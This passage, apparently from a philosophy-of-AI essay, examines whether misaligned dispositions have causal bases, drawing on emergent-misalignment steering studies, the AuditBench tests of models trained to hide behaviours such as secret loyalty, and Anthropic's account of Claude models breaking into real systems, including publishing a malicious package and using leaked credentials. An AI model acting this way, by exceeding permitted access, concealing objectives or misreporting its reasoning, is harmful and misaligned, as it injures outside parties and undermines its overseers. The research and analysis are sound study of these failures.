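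Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested addition more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 6,000 prompts, and averaged the differences between the two models' activations. Adding this average to the original model's activations, without changing its weights, led to harmful answers in all 16 categories tested, while the unsteered model gave almost none. At higher steering strengths, the output degenerated and the measured misalignment fell.

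The fine-tuning therefore changed the activations in a way that is enough, with a suitable prompt, to make harmful answers much more likely. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random vectors made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, so it is less clear how much of the effect is specific to that change.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) provides a better removal test. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They looked for the attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that contributed most to a direction associated with misalignment. For each fine-tuned model they chose five heads out of 368, and three of the five were the same in all three models. While each model wrote its answers, they replaced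 the output of its five heads with what the same heads in the original model would have produced. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, no change | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

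The answers remained as coherent as before. The chosen heads therefore meet the requirement that a basis operate causally, and masking is a less likely explanation because the replacement only restored what the original model would have done. But these heads are only part of the basis, since more than half of the misaligned answers survived in the medical model and about a quarter in the other two. The test also used only nine prompts and one small model.

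### Blocking one basis and getting another

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, went further by using features to influence how training changed the weights. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give bad financial advice, then selected 20 features that could induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. They then fine-tuned the original model again, adding a penalty whenever one of these features moved in the misaligned direction from its value in the original model.

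Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned models on other kinds of bad data. On average across six domains, one setting reduced misalignment by 93%, raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points, and lowered performance on the narrow task by about 4%. Penalising randomly chosen features did not reduce misalignment by a comparable amount.

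This is the strongest evidence that a small set of features is operative in emergent misalignment, since it combines addition, reduction, random controls and an effect on training itself. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued the fine-tuning with the penalty in place, the misalignment gradually returned. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model eliminated the misalignment again, so it still depended on that layer. They searched the layer again and found other features that could also induce misalignment. Training had apparently built a different basis for much the same disposition. When they penalised both sets of features, misalignment stayed lower.

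This is consistent with the argument for the causal thesis, which implies that a misaligned model has some basis for its misalignment but gives no reason to expect the same basis after further training.

### Does the same basis turn up in other models?

Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues (2025) had suggested that misalignment has a more unified basis. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team found a single direction that made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models behave better.

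Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this doesn't always carry over. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from fine-tuning on medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

They then took the model fine-tuned on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, whereas ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. So the medical direction seems to play a causal role in the medical model's misaligned answers, but ablating the insecure-code direction as a general remedy would have made that model worse.

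Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, misalignment was greatest on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the fine-tuning data. The correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and misalignment averaged −0.73. Models that the researchers only told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

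These results don't directly contradict the transfer that Ustaomeroglu and Qu found, because most of the domains they tested were kinds of advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions for advice. "Misalignment" may cover several dispositions with different bases, just as "fragile" covers wine glasses and eggshells. The evidence for the phenomenon is also less stable than it first appeared. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that the effect depended heavily on superficial features of the training data, and that internal changes reported in earlier work did not consistently track misaligned behaviour.

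Similar geometry doesn't guarantee similar effects. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that the vectors for personality traits were arranged in much the same way in four models, but their relation to the direction for refusing requests clearly predicted safety behaviour only in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Auditing for a hidden behaviour

In all these experiments, the researchers already knew which disposition they were trying to explain, but an auditor may not. Marks and colleagues (2025) had teams investigate a model trained to have a hidden objective. According to Wang and colleagues, some teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the problem and trace it to the training data.

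*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such methods work on 56 models. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and had been trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the behaviour each time. When the agent used only ordinary conversation, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's activations.

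Tools that used activations helped with some models. The average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker form of training against confession. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, and steering the models towards honesty reduced the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%.

AuditBench measures whether an investigator can identify a disposition, not whether a feature causes it. An activation that leads the agent to the right guess is only a correlate until someone tests it by intervention. The researchers did know roughly where the basis was, because they had added the behaviour through small sets of extra weights, called adapters, and left the original weights unchanged. The adapters pass all three tests, since the model shows the behaviour much more strongly with them than without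 them. But looking at the adapters doesn't tell an auditor whether the model flatters its users or favours a foreign government.

### Compact, readable and specific bases

The argument for the causal thesis implies that each of a network's dispositions has a causal basis, but not that the basis is compact, understandable to people or limited to one behaviour. Failing to find a basis with these properties is therefore no evidence against the thesis, and finding one establishes something that the argument can't.

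The bases found so far have been compact to varying degrees. Five attention heads accounted for much of the misalignment in two of Haseeb and Tahir's models, but less in the third. The 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B accounted for nearly all of the misalignment after a short period of training, but not after a longer one.

How easily researchers can find a basis may depend on their method as much as on the model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method for persona vectors failed to produce a usable direction for some traits. The researchers recovered such a direction by transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned model.

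Specificity has been the hardest to achieve. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned to have a different trait. A shared direction accounted for about half the size of each version's change in activations. No two changes pointed in opposite directions, even when the traits were behavioural opposites. Much of what fine-tuning changes in a model may therefore have little to do with the trait it instils, and the same could be true of the difference that Cao and colleagues used for steering.

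Removing a property that serves several purposes can do damage. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied a language model's errors on medical questions. A probe could detect one type of failure, but steering did not correct it, and the probe's confidence in a case was unrelated to the effect of steering. About 88% of the signal that distinguished the failures overlapped with activity the model needed for the task. Erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

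## What does reasoning about AI alignment gain from the thesis?

The causal thesis matters when a model has passed its tests and its developers must decide whether there is any reason to look inside it. They don't need the thesis to run a steering experiment later. A central worry in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is that a model might behave well in every test and badly in some situation nobody thought to try.

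Suppose models A and B run on the same program and have passed the same tests, but only A would attack a stranger's computer in a certain untested situation. What we know about networks then supports this argument:

1. In some untested situation, A and B would behave differently, or would have different chances of behaving in some way. (Supposition)
2. The input, the software, the hardware and everything else outside the weights would be the same for both. (Supposition)
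3. With all of that held fixed, a network's weights settle what it does, or its chance of doing it. (Premise)
4. So A's weights and B's weights would differ in that situation. (From 1 to 3)
5. The situation would not itself change either model's weights. (Premise)
6. So A's weights and B's weights already differ. (From 4 and 5)

The conclusion is that the two models differ now, even if the supposed situation never arises. Someone who inspected them could therefore in principle find the difference before it did any harm.

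An auditor often has only one model, A, to examine. B can then be an imaginary network that matches A in every test and behaves well everywhere else. A's weights differ from those of any such network.

The conclusion alone, though, does little to help an inspector. Any two separately trained models will have different weights, and most of the differences may be unrelated to attacking strangers.

### What the tests missed

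In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

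In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with a disposable email address and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested the model in a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. If the exercise ran the same weights that Anthropic had audited, whatever they contributed to the attack was already present when the audits produced reassuring results.

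Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks designed to teach the model to respect boundaries and one without. In some of these tasks, success was impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version trained without the boundary tasks did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it.

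Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake. It later took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. The experiment used simulated exercises, so it doesn't show what the rejected version would have done in the real exercise. But it is a good reason not to treat two models as equally safe just because the available tests barely distinguish them.

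Inspecting the model's activations proved less useful than the argument might lead us to hope. In its written reasoning for 234 actions, Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into prose, and for 44 of these actions the tool's output indicated that the surroundings were real. That output can include fabrications, however, and Anthropic treats the mismatch as only weak evidence that the written reasoning misrepresented the model's internal state. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier claim, which was based on what the models wrote, that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated.

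Anthropic learned more by editing the record of the incident and rerunning Mythos 5 from just before it committed to uploading the package. When researchers added evidence that the target was real, the share of reruns in which the model mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of reruns with or without the added evidence. These are behavioural tests, and they worked because the researchers knew from the incident which situation to test.

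### A basis without an aim

A disposition can have a basis that contains nothing like a goal, so the attack does not by itself show that Mythos 5 had a harmful goal inside it. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine with such a basis, though the paper uses it to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour and not only on what the behaviour is or would be.

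Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can answer anything sensibly, yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance.

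Block suggests that the programmers might write the replies that an Aunt Bertha would give. Suppose they decide that Aunt Bertha loves visitors, so her replies tend to lead to an invitation, whatever anyone types. The machine is then disposed to steer conversations towards a visit. The causal basis of this disposition is the recorded conversations and the search mechanism, which were in place before anyone typed a word. But the machine only matches strings and prints the next one. It has no state that represents a visit as something to bring about. Since the machine satisfies the causal thesis, the thesis can't imply that a system with a goal-like disposition represents a goal.

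*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If this is right, Block's case against behaviourism fails. The point about Aunt Bertha still holds, because it doesn't depend on whether the machine lacks intelligence, or why.

A better objection is that no language model could work like this. There are far more possible prompts than any network has weights, so a network must compute its answers to most prompts instead of looking them up. It therefore probably uses some of the same machinery for many prompts. Even so, that machinery might represent facts without representing an aim. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without being given the rules or shown a board. Probes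 could read the contents of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and when researchers edited those activations, the moves it predicted changed to match. Othello-GPT therefore represents the board and uses that representation, but these experiments don't establish whether it also wants to make legal moves.

### What it takes to want something

This is difficult partly because a desire doesn't produce any particular behaviour on its own. Block credits Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach with this objection to behaviourism. Someone who wants an ice cream will take one only if they realise it is an ice cream and have no stronger reason to refuse. Likewise, Mythos 5 might have attacked because it was indifferent to harming real people, or because it mistakenly believed everyone involved was simulated.

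The edited records help distinguish between these possibilities. If a mistaken belief had been the whole explanation, evidence that the target was real should have made Mythos 5 less likely to attack. Such evidence did not make it less likely to attack until researchers added a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

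In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions only read data. Both models attacked real systems, but they responded to different evidence, so it would be a mistake to attribute the same beliefs and desires to them.

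Philosophers also disagree about what a desire is. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply several theories of desire to language agents, which combine a language model with a program that stores observations, plans and goals as text. Their main example is a group of agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

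| Theory | What wanting a party requires | What the causal thesis adds |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism | A disposition to act in ways that would tend to bring about a party if the agent's beliefs were true | The desire has a causal basis of some kind |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that an observer can explain well by attributing this desire and suitable beliefs | The behaviour has a basis, but the basis need not resemble the desire |
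| Representationalism | An internal state that represents a party and has the causal role of a desire | There is something to examine, which may or may not include such a state |

A dispositionalist can infer a desire from the right pattern of dispositions, then use the causal thesis to conclude that the desire has a causal basis. But the pattern is hard to establish. A tendency to alter failing tests under one prompt is a disposition, but a much narrower one than a tendency to do whatever would get the tests to pass. Some dispositionalists also require more than behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so a system without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer. On a similar view of desire, finding what produces a model's outputs would not settle whether it wants anything.

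Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett judge whether a system has beliefs and desires by how well attributing them predicts its behaviour. Dennett adds that the attribution must explain the behaviour better than treating the system as a physical object or an artefact would, which avoids attributing desires to thermometers. Mythos 5 is a fairly good candidate by this test. To get its package published, it tried one email provider after another, hunted for a phone number and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. The obvious explanation for such varied actions is that they all served to solve the exercise, and Anthropic found no sign of any further goal.

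Other results fit this picture less well. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder about the scope of the task was the last thing it had received, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. In reply, they suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals, or that a stable goal such as pleasing the user might explain behaviour that looks inconsistent. An interpretationist can investigate both suggestions without knowing anything about the causal basis. An interpretationist would also have to say that the Aunt Bertha machine wants visitors, unless some further condition excludes it.

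The causal thesis is most useful to the representationalist, who holds that whether a system has beliefs and desires depends on the nature of the causal basis. Jerry Fodor required beliefs and desires to be states that have meaning, have causal powers and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences in a Smallville agent's memory meet all three conditions. This is plausible, provided that a stored sentence, such as one about planning a party, affects what the agent does. If the language model ignored that sentence and planned parties anyway, the stored goal would have no effect, like an activation that no later weights use. Deleting the sentence and rerunning the agent would be a simple test.

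Even if the sentence passes, it shows that the whole agent wants a party, not that the network at its centre does. A goal that comes from training isn't written in such a file, so representationalists must look for it in the network's weights and activations. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to find the question easier than interpretationists do, because researchers have complete access to a network's internal states. That seems optimistic, because experimenters have often found information in a network that the network barely uses.

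### Predicting answers from a single belief

One advantage of interpretationism is that people can test it on outputs alone. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder asked whether attributing one degree of belief to a model is enough to predict its answers to many different questions about the same case. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

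For each case, a model gave 16 answers: a numerical probability, two judgements on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions. Many of the decisions were equivalent. For example, in one, the model had to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%. In another, it could take a bet that would win 9 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 otherwise. In a third, missing a case was nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient. Anyone concerned only with the average payoff should answer all three the same way.

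Let *z* be the model's degree of belief and τ the probability at which a prompt implies that it should act. In one version of the analysis, if the model has no general bias towards acting or not acting,

odds of acting = (odds of *z* / odds of τ)^β,

where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and a larger β means that the model follows the threshold more strictly. Suppose *z* is 0.2 and β is 4. If τ is 0.1, the model acts with a probability of about 0.96. If τ is one third, the probability is about 0.06. A single number for each case thus predicts a whole series of decisions.

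Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, which were often more reluctant to act when a prompt described the decision as a bet. For the most capable models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Allowing each model two degrees of belief per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

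This is strong evidence that capable models answer such questions coherently. It does not identify the causal basis of the answers, because the researchers calculated *z* from the outputs and did not locate it in any network. Block's programmers could choose a probability for each case and write 16 replies to match it. The analysis would then predict the machine's answers very well, although the machine would contain only the replies. In a network, one internal state might influence all 16 answers, or training might have brought several separate processes into agreement. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by changing a candidate activation and checking whether all the answers shift together as they would if *z* changed. Smolin and Wilder explicitly leave open whether a belief requires any particular kind of internal state.

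They also found that part of the basis may lie outside the weights. They had two models write several independent lines of reasoning about each case, and asked the model for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case depended on which line of reasoning it had written. The study concerns belief rather than desire, since most of the decision prompts specified the threshold or the payoffs and the models did not have to supply their own goals.

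### Is this trivial, or empty?

The bare claim that each disposition has some causal basis is trivial for networks, since nobody ever doubted that weights produce behaviour, and an engineer could give the argument about models A and B without having heard of Prior and colleagues. The argument is still useful, because people can accept that weights produce behaviour and overlook what follows. It is easy to assume that two versions of a model are about equally safe because they score about the same, or that a model has a particular goal because something in its weights produces the behaviour. Calling the thesis trivial also assumes that the basis lies in the weights, which may be false of a system with memory, tools and retrieved documents.

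A related objection is that citing a basis is as empty as saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", as Molière's doctor does. This is true if we can describe the basis only as "whatever makes the model attack". Morphine is a better explanation of sleep because chemists can identify it without mentioning sleep. Similarly, the attention heads that contribute to misaligned answers are a better explanation because researchers can identify them without mentioning those answers.

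Anthropic's explanation of its incidents falls between these extremes. Anthropic attributes them partly to recklessness, meaning a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. This names a disposition and connects the attacks with behaviour elsewhere, but it doesn't identify the basis, which is whatever in Mythos 5 produced the attacks. In simulated programming tasks unrelated to security, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic also searched the model's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single cause. Even a complete history of the training would explain only how the model acquired the basis and would leave open what the basis is, although it might be enough to keep the next model from acquiring it.

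### Acting because it wanted to

Opus 4.7 attacked a company while looking for a flag, and we would naturally explain this by saying that it wanted the flag. If a desire is a disposition and the impotence thesis is true, the desire's causal basis produced the model's actions, together with the prompt and whatever the model had found so far, and the desire itself caused none of them. Since the thesis applies equally to people, it gives no special reason to deny that AI systems have desires.

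The explanation could still be correct in the weaker sense that Jackson allows for "it broke because it was fragile". "It attacked because it wanted the flag" would then mean that the attack came from a tendency to pursue the flag rather than from some quirk in the last message the model received. If dispositions can be causes, as McKitrick argues, we can read the sentence literally, as saying that the desire caused the attack. Representationalists can read it this way even if the impotence thesis is true, because they regard a desire as an internal state with causal powers, which could be part of the basis.

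Whichever view is right, someone trying to prevent another attack by changing the network has to change the causal basis. But knowing what a model wants can be useful even if the wanting causes nothing, because it helps predict what the model will do when its first method fails. A developer who knew only which weights had produced Mythos 5's first attempt to register an email address might have blocked the email provider and considered the problem solved. One who knew that the model was trying to publish a package would have expected it to try another provider.
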